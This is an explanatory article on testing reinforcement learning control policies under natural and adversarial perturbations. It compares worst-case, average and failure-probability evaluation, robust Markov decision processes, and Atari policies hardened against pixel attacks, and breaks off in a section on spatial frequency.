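# Testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents under natural perturbations, not only worst-case attacks

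## What is changed when a control policy is perturbed, and when is the change natural?

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a *policy*, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, walk, grasp objects, drive and manage energy use.

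Most of these policies are trained in a simulator and then used in the real world, which the simulator never matches exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, or, as *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) notes for self-driving cars, the surrounding drivers may behave in new ways. Such a difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a *distribution shift*. A policy that does well under *nominal conditions*, the unperturbed version of its task, can do badly after a distribution shift.

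A tester can search for the change that most harms a control policy, or expose the policy to changes that occur without an adversary, such as a dimmer camera image, a heavier load or a delayed motor command. Papers report both kinds of result as "robustness", although the two tests measure different things.

### A walking robot and its loop

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, uses a simulated humanoid robot called the Unitree G1. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an *observation*, here a list of 123 numbers about the robot's condition, and returns an *action*, a list of 37 numbers that command its joints. The simulator then uses those commands, the robot's mass and the properties of the floor to compute the robot's new *state*, a step called the *transition*. The *episode* ends after 1,000 rounds, or 20 seconds.

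The state is the full physical situation at one instant, and the observation is the information the sensors pass on, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Each transition also produces a *reward* $r_t$, which might be higher the closer the robot keeps to a requested speed. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, $R = \sum_t r_t$, though many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *Cost*, $c_t$, is counted separately. For example, the simulator might add one unit whenever a joint reaches its mechanical limit. The episode's total cost, $C = \sum_t c_t$, can be compared with an allowed budget $d$.

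### Where a change can enter

Chen and colleagues sort perturbations into six types by where they enter this loop. The everyday causes below are examples for the walking robot.

| Point of entry | What differs from nominal | An everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The readings that reach the policy | A tilt sensor drifts as it warms up |
| Action | The command that reaches the joints | A badly calibrated motor overshoots |
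| Physics | The response of body and floor to the same command | The robot carries a heavy bag |
| Reward or cost signal | The score for a step | A faulty contact sensor miscounts footfalls |
| Timing | When readings and commands arrive | A busy onboard computer sends commands late |
| Look or layout of the scene | Appearance, or the place of objects and goals | Evening light, or a chair in a new spot |

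How a perturbation affects an episode depends on where it enters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) points out that a false observation leaves the physical world unchanged. It affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision. A change in the physics can affect the episode even if the decision stays the same. If a robot steps on ice, its foot slides whatever the policy commands, and the episode continues from a different state.

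Reward differs from the other targets of perturbation because a trained policy no longer uses it. Schott and colleagues therefore leave reward changes out of their account of robustness during deployment. A corrupted reward harms the policy during training, by teaching it the wrong behaviour, so Chen and colleagues corrupt the reward at that stage and then evaluate the resulting policy under nominal conditions.

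The boundaries between the categories are partly conventional. Chen and colleagues classify a motor with 80% of its normal strength as a physics change, but a constant offset on every motor command as an action change. Schott and colleagues treat any altered action as an altered transition, since the robot's intended command no longer has its usual effect. Some scene changes also belong to more than one category. Poor light affects only the camera's images, but a goal in a new place can also change the physics and the reward.

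### Natural and adversarial changes

A perturbation at any of the six points of entry can be natural or adversarial. For example, either noise or an attacker can corrupt an observation. A perturbation is *adversarial* if a person or an optimisation procedure chose it to make the policy fail, and *natural* if it arose without any such choice.

To express this difference, Schott and colleagues write $\Phi(\phi \mid \pi)$ for the probability of meeting an alteration $\phi$ when the policy is $\pi$. An attacker studies $\pi$ first, so this probability depends on the policy. The probability of rain does not, so it can be written as $\Phi(\phi)$. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, makes the same distinction for images, defining harmful changes $\xi(s, \pi)$, which a procedure may compute from both the image $s$ and the policy, and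 fixed changes $\xi(s)$, such as a slight rotation or a shift in brightness, which may use no information about the policy.

The notation is slightly too simple, because a natural change can also depend on the policy $\pi$. For example, a policy with a stamping gait heats its motors more than a smooth one does, so it is more likely to have a hot motor even when nobody is attacking it. A better test is whether the change was selected because it makes the policy fail, though dependence on $\pi$ is the usual sign of such selection.

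The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is natural. An adversarial change can be too small to see, and a natural one can make every limb 50% heavier. Motive is also a poor guide. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes unintentional accidents from intentional deception by malicious actors, which is a sensible way to divide real-world causes. But a gust of wind is adversarial if a safety engineer finds it by searching for the worst possible one, even though the engineer has no malice.

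Three sorts of case cause trouble in practice. One is a matter of vocabulary. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, include a "random attacker" among their attacks, which simply draws the false observation uniformly from a permitted range. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, add bell-curve noise to the observations and actions of a simulated runner and caption the result an adversary attack. Nobody picked those draws to defeat the policy, so they count as natural here, if rather crude. Real sensor errors often persist, and fresh noise at every step does not imitate a gyroscope that reads two degrees off for the whole walk. (Chen and colleagues offer both versions.)

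The amount of damage a perturbation does also does not determine whether it is noise or an attack. Liu and colleagues tried an optimised attack that looks for the observation that most changes the policy's choice of action. In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, this attack was less effective at causing safety violations than random noise. It is still an attack because it was optimised, although it was optimised to change the action rather than to cause safety violations.

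Realistic changes are harder to classify when they are found by a search. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) trained opponents against fixed "victim" policies in contests between simulated humanoids. In a penalty shoot-out, the winning opponent never stood up or touched the victim. It positioned its body on the ground so that the victim's policy chose bad actions. Every observation was physically possible, but the opponent's behaviour was adversarial because it was trained to beat that victim. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who tries a thousand ordinary combinations of load and friction and reports only the worst. Each combination might occur on a normal working day, but the engineer chose the reported one because the policy failed on it.

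The settings of a test can also introduce selection. Korkmaz's rotations are fixed changes by definition, but the angle is 1.4 degrees in one Atari game and 5 degrees in another. Different games may well need different angles, but if a tester chooses them after seeing which ones hurt performance, the perturbation depends partly on the policy.

Finally, a rare event is different from a shift. In training the G1, Chen and colleagues draw floor friction from between 0.2 and 1.1, multiply limb masses by between 0.7 and 1.3, and delay actions by 20 to 60 milliseconds. If the draws are independent and the three possible delays are equally likely, about one episode in 300 will combine a floor in the most slippery tenth of the range, limbs in the heaviest tenth and the longest delay. That combination is a rare event inside the training distribution. The same benchmark also tests with friction of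 0.1, which is a shift because more training on the old ranges would never produce it.

Whether a condition is a shift depends on the training as much as on the condition. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a toy world in which an agent crosses a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. They deliberately train the agent on a single layout. They note that if the agent had practised on many layouts, crossing the moved bridge would no longer require much generalisation.

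### Three evaluation targets

A test also needs a rule for judging the policy from many episodes. Let $\phi$ now stand for one complete set of conditions (friction, load, delay and so on), and let $J(\pi, \phi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under those conditions. There are three common targets.

The lowest return over a *perturbation set* $U$, the collection of changes that the test may choose from, is

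$$W(\pi) = \min_{\phi \in U} J(\pi, \phi).$$

This is *worst-case evaluation*. For observations, $U$ is often the set of all changes within a size limit $\epsilon$. Under the most common measure of size, no number in the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. Testers can rarely compute the minimum, so they run an attack and report the worst result it finds, which may be higher than the true minimum.

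The expected return over a distribution $D$ of conditions is

$$M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, \phi)\,].$$

Here each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs, and someone has to say how often that is.

The *failure probability*, in its cost version, is

$$F(\pi) = \Pr_{\phi \sim D}\,[\,C > d\,],$$

the chance that an episode under conditions from $D$ exceeds its cost budget.

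Expected return and worst-case return can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a robot might meet dry floors 90% of the time, wet floors 9% and ice 1%. Policy A earns returns of 100, 90 and 10 on these surfaces, and policy B earns 80, 80 and 70. A has the better expected return, 98.2 against 79.9, but B has the better worst case, 70 against 10. Which measure to use depends on the consequences of the robot falling on the ice.

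The failure probability differs from a more common safety constraint, which requires only that the *average* cost stay within budget. With a budget of 20, nine episodes at zero cost and one at 200 meet that constraint exactly, even though one episode in ten went far over budget. Chen and colleagues formally define their constraint as an average, but for their drawer-opening task they report the share of episodes within budget, which is more informative about the risk to people near the robot.

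### Robustness and safety

A robust policy is not necessarily safe. Robustness means that performance, usually the return, holds up when conditions change. Safety means that harmful outcomes either do not occur or stay within an agreed limit.

Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a policy would seem robust if judged only by its return. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. Under nominal conditions, a policy from a standard safety-constrained method averaged a return of 703 and a cost of 1.3. The researchers then made slight changes to the policy's observations, chosen to *raise* its return. The return rose to 714 and the cost to 121.

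The same mechanism applies beyond that robot. When breaking the rule can increase reward, some policies get more reward than the best policy that stays within budget, and Liu and colleagues prove that all of them exceed the budget. They also prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the best permitted policy uses its whole budget on average. That leaves no margin, so even a modest disturbance can push the policy over budget.

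A policy can also be safe but useless because it performs its task poorly. When the same researchers trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle, one of their training methods produced a policy with zero cost under every attack they list, but its return was only 0.65, compared with 187 for the standard method.

Return reflects safety only to the extent that the reward accounts for it. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the reward captures everything the designers count as good behaviour, so a policy that walks into the lava also gets a lower return. When cost is a separate signal, a test has to report both return and cost.

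### From image attacks to wider tests

The modern literature began with changes to pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested policies for four Atari games. The attack calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then shifted every pixel slightly in that direction. In many cases a shift of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the return by half or more. An 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered picture in that format would erase the attack. The result exposed a real weakness in the networks, but an ordinary camera would never produce this disturbance.

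*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) independently reported the same weakness. According to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this early work compared worst-case perturbations with Gaussian noise, so natural variation was included from the start, though mostly as a baseline. Also in 2017, Leike and colleagues listed distribution shift and adversaries as separate problems.

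Later work widened the range of tests. Gleave attacked through another agent's behaviour instead of through pixels, and Liu and colleagues considered cost as well as return. By 2025, Gu and colleagues offered random and adversarial changes to observations, actions and physics across more than sixty tasks. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues added changes to timing and a broader set of scene changes. They ran 273 perturbation settings, most of which no attacker had chosen.

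## Why can a policy pass a worst-case test and still fail under ordinary change?

A worst-case result applies only to the conditions in its perturbation set. Suppose an engineer has proved that a policy's return never falls below some number $L$ anywhere in the set $U$. Then, for any condition $\phi$,

$$\phi \in U \quad \text{implies} \quad J(\pi,\phi) \ge W(\pi) \ge L.$$

The bound holds for any change $\phi$ in $U$, whether an attacker, a passing cloud or a worn bearing caused it. For a change outside $U$, the bound gives no information, and the policy may perform well or fail.

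### Five grey levels and one pixel

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined a set $B(s)$ of false observations that an adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. For Atari games, they rescaled pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and let each pixel change by at most 1/255, which is one grey level. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies with the same limit, then attacked them with limits of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255.

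In one sense this set is enormous. A greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, and if each may go up one level, go down one or stay put, the number of permitted frames has over 3,300 digits. But all of them look almost exactly like the original. Compare two ordinary changes, using for the second a frame whose left half is black and whose right half is white:

| Change to the frame | Pixels affected | Largest change to any pixel | Average change per pixel |
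|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at the training limit | Up to 7,056 | 1 level (0.004) | Up to 1 level |
| Brightness raised by 5 levels | 7,056 | 5 levels (0.020) | 5 levels |
| Picture shifted sideways by one pixel | 84 | 255 levels (1.0) | 3 levels |

The brightness change is five times the training limit. It equals the largest change that Oikarinen and colleagues allowed in their attacks, and one more level would exceed that too. The shift is 255 times the training limit, because one column of pixels turns from white to black. A softer edge would reduce this change, but a one-pixel shift stays within the training limit only if neighbouring pixels differ by at most one level everywhere in the picture.

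Korkmaz used larger changes than these. In three games, she offset brightness by 20 to 40 levels and also changed the contrast. She also shifted the image by one or two pixels. Policies hardened against perturbations of 1/255 often collapsed under these changes.

Measuring the size of a perturbation differently does not solve the problem. The shift changes each pixel less on average than the brightness change does, so both would fall within an average limit of 5 levels per pixel. But an attacker could stay within the same limit and turn 138 pixels from black to white, which is enough to draw a false ball in a game of Pong.

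Limits on sensor error leave similar gaps. For their simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues set limits such as 0.05 or 0.075 on changes to normalised readings. If normalising means dividing by a reading's usual spread, and a robot's tilt has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, then 0.075 permits an error of 0.75 degrees. A gyroscope that reads two degrees off exceeds that limit. Late readings often exceed the limits too. If a joint turns at 100 degrees per second and its sensor reports 40 milliseconds late, the reading is wrong by 4 degrees.

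A slippery floor is outside $B(s)$ however large the limit is, because the set contains only false observations and friction changes the true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a different model for changes in mass or length. Oikarinen and colleagues say their method does not address changing environment conditions, among other things, and warn that terms like "certified defense" may sound very convincing to a non-expert.

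### When an attack finds nothing

Ordinary changes inside the set can cause trouble too, because most published tests prove no lower bound $L$ and report only the return $A$ under an attack, which may be higher than the true minimum:

$$L \le W(\pi) \le A.$$

A natural condition inside the set cannot score below $W(\pi)$, but it can score below $A$. Liu and colleagues observed a case of this for cost, in which a simulated car broke its safety limits more often under random noise than under an optimised attack.

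Some attacks lower a policy's return far more than others. Zhang and colleagues attacked a standard policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The policy earned a return of 4,620 when undisturbed. An attack from earlier work, guided by an estimate of future return, reduced this to 4,589. Another, which looked for the observation that most changed the robot's action, reduced it to 4,469. A tester who ran only these two attacks would have called the policy robust. A third attack, under the same limit, cut the return to 914. It learned a new estimate of how much return each action would bring this policy, then looked for observations that made the policy choose poor actions.

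Oikarinen and colleagues found a policy for which the attack result was even less informative. After standard training, it scored 21 at Pong, the maximum, both with and without an attack at 1/255. They then measured its *greedy worst-case reward*. At each step, this test uses bounds on the network's outputs to list the actions that a permitted perturbation might trigger, then takes the one the policy rates lowest. The policy scored −21, the lowest possible.

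That estimated score can be too low, because the list may include actions that no perturbation can trigger, or too high, because always taking the lowest-rated action may miss a worse sequence. In a small check on another game, Freeway, the estimate matched an exhaustive search in every episode at three perturbation sizes and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others. The Pong result is therefore good reason for doubt, but strictly speaking, the policy's true minimum could be anywhere between −21 and 21.

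To get a true lower bound on the worst-case return, every approximation must err on the pessimistic side. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compute a list that includes every action an adversary might trigger. Assuming that the agent takes the worst action on the list at every future step gives a lower bound. They train a neural network to estimate this bound, so the value they use is approximate.

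They also criticise certificates that cover one action at a time. In their illustration, two routes lead home, and one passes close to a bomb. Proving that a perturbation can only slightly alter each step does little to show that the route near the bomb is safe.

### How bad and how often

Even a perfectly computed worst-case score doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,168. Random perturbations within a set limit lowered the score by 8%, to 2,915, while the strongest attack under the same limit lowered it to 734. The score of 734 doesn't show how often observations like those in the attack occur, if they occur at all.

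This matters whenever users have their own standard for failure. Suppose a warehouse counts any run with a return below 60 as a failure. One policy earns 55 under every condition in the set. Another earns 90, except under a combination of conditions that occurs once in ten thousand runs, where it earns 20. The first policy has the higher worst-case return, but it fails on every run.

Control engineers faced the same problem long before deep reinforcement learning. They calculate a margin, the largest amount of uncertainty for which every possible version of a system still meets its requirement. *Fast Construction of Robustness Degradation Function* (2008) notes that the share of versions meeting the requirement can stay close to 1 even when the uncertainty far exceeds that margin.

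### Planning against Nature

An engineer who worries about friction can put friction in the set. The usual framework is the *robust Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process lists states, actions and rewards, and gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The robust version replaces the single table of probabilities $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible ones and looks for the policy

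$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P),$$

where $R$ is the expected return, with later rewards discounted. Chen and colleagues credit the classical formulation to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who both published in 2005. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents it as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent called Nature then picks the table that hurts it most.

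Planning is manageable if Nature may choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, without regard to its choices elsewhere. Such a set is called *rectangular*. The planner starts with a guess $v(s)$ at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces it:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,].$$

The planner evaluates each action under the worst allowed probabilities $p$, then takes the action with the best worst-case value. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, each round of updates cuts the largest possible error in the values by at least a tenth, so the values converge.

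Engineers often build the set from data by recording transitions, estimating their probabilities and including every table within a margin of error. Grand-Clément gives the resulting guarantee as an exercise. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true table, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least its worst-case return over the set, because its return cannot fall below that minimum when the true table is in the set.

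However, the 95% refers to sampling error in estimating one fixed environment. If the engineer recorded data only on dry floors, more of that data will shrink the margin of error for dry floors, but the set will still not include wet floors.

### What a larger set costs

One remedy is to enlarge the set until it contains everything that might happen. The standard objection is that planning against such a set is too conservative, because the policy gives up return in likely conditions to protect against unlikely or impossible ones.

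In the pixel example, the test must let the adversary change each pixel by up to 255 levels to cover a one-pixel shift across a black-and-white edge. But at a limit of 128, the adversary can already replace every frame with the same plain grey, so no policy can guarantee more reward than it would get by ignoring the screen. Zhang and colleagues restrict their adversary because an unbounded one can make the problem trivial.

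Another problem with rectangular sets is that they can include impossible combinations of conditions. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a wind that stays the same all day. Its probability of arriving on time is $p$ on the way out and $1-p$ on the way back, where $p$ is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Each on-time leg earns 1, so a trip earns $p + (1-p) = 1$ on average in any wind. In a rectangular set, the worst case is chosen separately for each leg, so both legs get a probability of 0.2 and the trip earns only 0.4 on average. If staying on the ground earns 0.5, the planner grounds the drone to guard against a wind that blows against it in both directions, which cannot happen.

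A larger set can also remove the benefit of learning during use. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a hidden setting that never changes decides which of two actions is right. A policy with a memory tries one action, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can guarantee a return of 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. If the set also includes all the intermediate worlds, the best guarantee drops to 2.37, because in one of those worlds both actions succeed half the time and there is nothing to learn. This loss matters for robots because a heavy load or a worn motor persists, and a policy could adapt to it.

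Robust training does not always lower return. On a simulated humanoid, one of Zhang and colleagues' training methods raised the undisturbed return from 5,271 to 6,624. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Oikarinen and colleagues' method lowered it from 5,566 to 4,724. Both methods allowed only small changes to observations, so neither result is evidence against the objection to large sets.

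### Sets with a better shape

One reply to the objection is to keep the large set but exclude the absurd combinations, for instance by requiring the same wind on both legs of the drone's flight. But Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even computing a fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Researchers have therefore looked for sets with special shapes that keep the computation manageable.

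*Factor* models (also called r-rectangular) build all the transition probabilities from a few shared ingredients. Nature may alter the ingredients, but each state mixes them in fixed, known proportions, so one change can affect many states together, as a wet floor would. Efficient planning is possible if the reward does not depend on the next state. Under that condition, Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case return is exactly the same as for the larger rectangular set. The worst version of each ingredient is the one that steers most towards low-value states, and it is the same in every state, so tying the states together does not limit the harm Nature can do. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise solves these models through their rectangular extensions. A set can therefore look more realistic and still give an equally pessimistic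 worst case.

"Lightning does not strike twice" models allow at most $k$ departures from the nominal probabilities in an episode. The planner counts the departures and includes the count in the state. This suits a walking robot that meets a few gusts of wind, but it is a poor fit for a heavy load, which changes the physics at every step and immediately uses up the allowed departures. The planner must also know when a departure has occurred, and Grand-Clément asks how it could know this if it sees only the states.

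A third approach gives Nature one budget to spread across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the known hardness result does not apply to such sets when the budget is small. This is useful progress on computation, but a small budget again leaves ordinary changes outside the set.

### Between the average and the worst case

Another reply keeps the set and changes how the test scores it. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale for image classifiers, with random perturbations at one end and the worst perturbation at the other. For a loss $\ell$ and conditions drawn from $D$, the scale is

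$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim D}\left[\ell(\phi)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit only the largest counts.

The earlier floor example, in which policy A did better on average and policy B did better on ice, shows the effect. Let the loss be 100 minus the return:

| $q$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 1.8 | 20.1 |
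| 2 | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 20.2 |
| Limit (worst case) | 90 | 30 |

A is better up to $q = 3$ and B from $q = 4$, but it is hard to think of a practical reason to prefer 3 to 4. More generally, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) finds no clear relation between $q$ and the resulting robustness, and adds that the quantity $q$ controls is difficult to compute during training. Conditional value at risk averages the results of the worst runs, and its setting, the share of runs included, is easier to interpret than $q$.

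Work in reinforcement learning has mostly combined average and worst-case performance. Oikarinen and colleagues add the ordinary training loss, weighted by $\kappa$, to an adversarial loss weighted by $1-\kappa$. Liang and colleagues train the policy to choose actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. A mixture is simple, but the worst condition keeps its full weight however rare it is. If a tester scored the two floor policies by a weighted sum of average and worst-case return, policy A would score higher only if the average had more than about 77% of the weight, and making ice a thousand times rarer would hardly change that threshold.

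Grand-Clément shows that requiring Nature to choose a probability distribution over tables, instead of a single table, often does not reduce the harm it can do. If Nature draws a new table at every step, independently for each state, the return depends only on the average probabilities, so the problem is again an ordinary robust one.

Loads and worn motors, by contrast, stay the same for a whole episode. Finding the policy with the best average return over such fixed conditions is intractable in general, even with two possible tables. Scoring an existing policy is much easier, because a tester can sample conditions, run episodes and average the returns.

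## Do policies hardened against pixel attacks withstand ordinary image changes?

By 2021, two training methods could make Atari policies almost immune to attacks that change each pixel by one grey level. Korkmaz then tested policies trained by these methods under simple changes to the whole picture, such as added brightness or a slight tilt, and concluded in 2023 that standard training produced more robust policies. The experiments show that hardening a policy against pixel attacks gives no general protection. They show less clearly whether hardening makes a policy worse under ordinary changes, because the results vary with the game, the kind of change and its strength.

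### How the two methods work

Both methods modify the deep Q-network, a common algorithm for games with few possible actions. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in frame $s$, and the policy takes the action with the highest value, $a^*$. An attack succeeds when a small change to the frame raises the estimated value of a worse action above that of $a^*$.

Zhang and colleagues developed SA-DDQN (State-Adversarial Double Deep Q-Network, also written SA-DQN). It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

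$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*}\ \big[\,Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\,\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

For each frame, training searches for the permitted false frame $\hat s$ that most favours another action over $a^*$. The penalty shrinks as the lead of $a^*$ grows, until $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every permitted frame.

RADIAL (Robust Adversarial Loss), from Oikarinen and colleagues, works with bounds. It pushes the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ on the value of each action. If the lower limit for the chosen action $a$ exceeds the upper limit for every rival $y$, no permitted change can alter the decision. Otherwise the ranges overlap, and the network pays

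$$\sum_y D(y)\,\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(y)\big), \qquad D(y) = \max\big(0,\ Q(a) - Q(y)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen action has a value of 10 that could fall to 8, and a rival has a value of 6 that could rise to 9. Then $D$ is 4, the overlap is 1, the extra margin is 2, and the penalty is $4 \times (1 + 2) = 12$. A rival with a value of 9.8 that could rise to 12 has a larger overlap of 4 but adds only 0.82 to the penalty, because swapping two nearly equal actions does little harm.

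SA-DQN and RADIAL both work well against small pixel attacks. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on the game BankHeist, an attack at 1/255 cut a standard policy's score from 1,326 to 30. The same attack lowered the SA-DQN policy's score of about 1,238 by less than one point and left the RADIAL policy's score at 1,350.

### Six changes that need no access to the policy

Korkmaz tested the policies with six fixed changes, applying each one in the same way to every frame of a game:

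| Change | What it does | Settings across five games |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Replaces each pixel $s$ with $\alpha s + \beta$ | $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 2.4, $\beta$ from −275 to 40 |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels |
| Rotation | Turns the frame about its centre | 1.4 to 5 degrees |
| Shift | Moves the frame sideways, vertically or both | 1 or 2 pixels in a direction |
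| Perspective | Moves the corners, as if the viewer stood slightly to one side | Largest corner movement 1 to 3 |
| Compression | Loses fine detail, as in a JPEG file | – |

Scores in different games have different scales, so Korkmaz reports a *normalised impact*:

$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{min}}}.$$

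The last term is a fixed minimum score for the game. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the minimum. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a standard policy that normally scores 21 scored −19.4 under compression, so the impact was $40.4/42 = 0.962$.

To measure how different a changed frame looks, Korkmaz used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It feeds both frames into an image-recognition network and compares the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally:

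$$d(s,\hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (z^l_{hw} - \hat z^l_{hw}) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z^l_{hw}$ and $\hat z^l_{hw}$ are the normalised activations for the two frames at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, and $w_l$ gives some channels more weight than others. The measure averages the squared differences over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions in each layer, then adds up these averages across layers. Identical frames have a distance of zero. The measure agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

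### Fixed changes compared with an attack

The first experiment tested standard policies in five games, with ten runs per condition. For comparison, Korkmaz ran Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action.

| Game | Impact of the attack | Impact of the six fixed changes |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.966 to 0.998 |
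| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.635 to 0.913 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.962 to 1.0 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.803 to 0.968 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.578 to 0.663 |

In 24 of the 30 comparisons, the fixed change did at least as much damage as the attack, although many of the differences are smaller than the statistical error. The fixed change had the smaller LPIPS distance in 27 of the 30. In Pong, for example, a slight change of perspective had a distance of 0.014 and lowered the score to −20.9, while the attack had a distance of 0.613 and lowered it to −20.8.

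Ordinary image changes are therefore enough to ruin these standard policies. This does not mean that they are as harmful as the worst case, because the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change and does not search for the lowest return. In JamesBond, the policy scored 285 points under that attack but only 45 under a brightness and contrast change, so the attack was clearly far from the worst possible.

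Which change is more visible also depends on the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS distances for another Atari game, Freeway. There, a one-degree rotation was more conspicuous than a pixel attack at 1/255, with a distance of 0.035 compared with 0.0018.

### Hardened policies compared with standard ones

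The second experiment compared SA-DDQN, RADIAL and standard policies in BankHeist and Pong, with the same settings as before. These are the impacts, so lower is better:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
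| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly every policy collapsed, with 31 of the 36 impacts at 0.96 or higher. This is strong evidence that hardening policies against changes of one grey level does not protect them against larger, ordinary-looking changes.

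The experiment is weak evidence that hardening does harm. Korkmaz notes that the settings were not tuned against the hardened policies, which counts in the experiment's favour. But these settings had already badly degraded the standard policies, so the hardened ones had little room to do worse. Every gap larger than 0.05 favours a hardened policy. The most striking gap is under blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN lost 0.003 of its score and the standard policy lost 0.983.

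The evidence that hardening does harm comes from another test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of changes to brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness pushed the impact on the hardened policy close to 1 but barely affected the standard policy. An offset of 20 is about 8% of the range from black to white. Korkmaz reports that hardened policies were also less robust across a wide range of settings for the other three changes. This test is much better evidence than the table because the standard policy was still playing well, so a difference between the policies could show up.

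The brightness result may also show an attack missing a failure within its own limit. An attack limited to 5/255 could shift every pixel equally by 4 levels, yet under such an attack in BankHeist, Oikarinen and colleagues' SA-DQN policy kept 91% of its score and their RADIAL policy kept 88%. The two papers trained their policies separately, so confirming this would require running both tests on the same policy.

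### The frequency explanation

Korkmaz explains the trade-off by *spatial frequency*. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the frame, like gradual shading from left to right, while high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$, the energy at frequency $f$ is

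$$E(f) = \sum_{\max(u,v)=f} |F(u,v)|^2.$$

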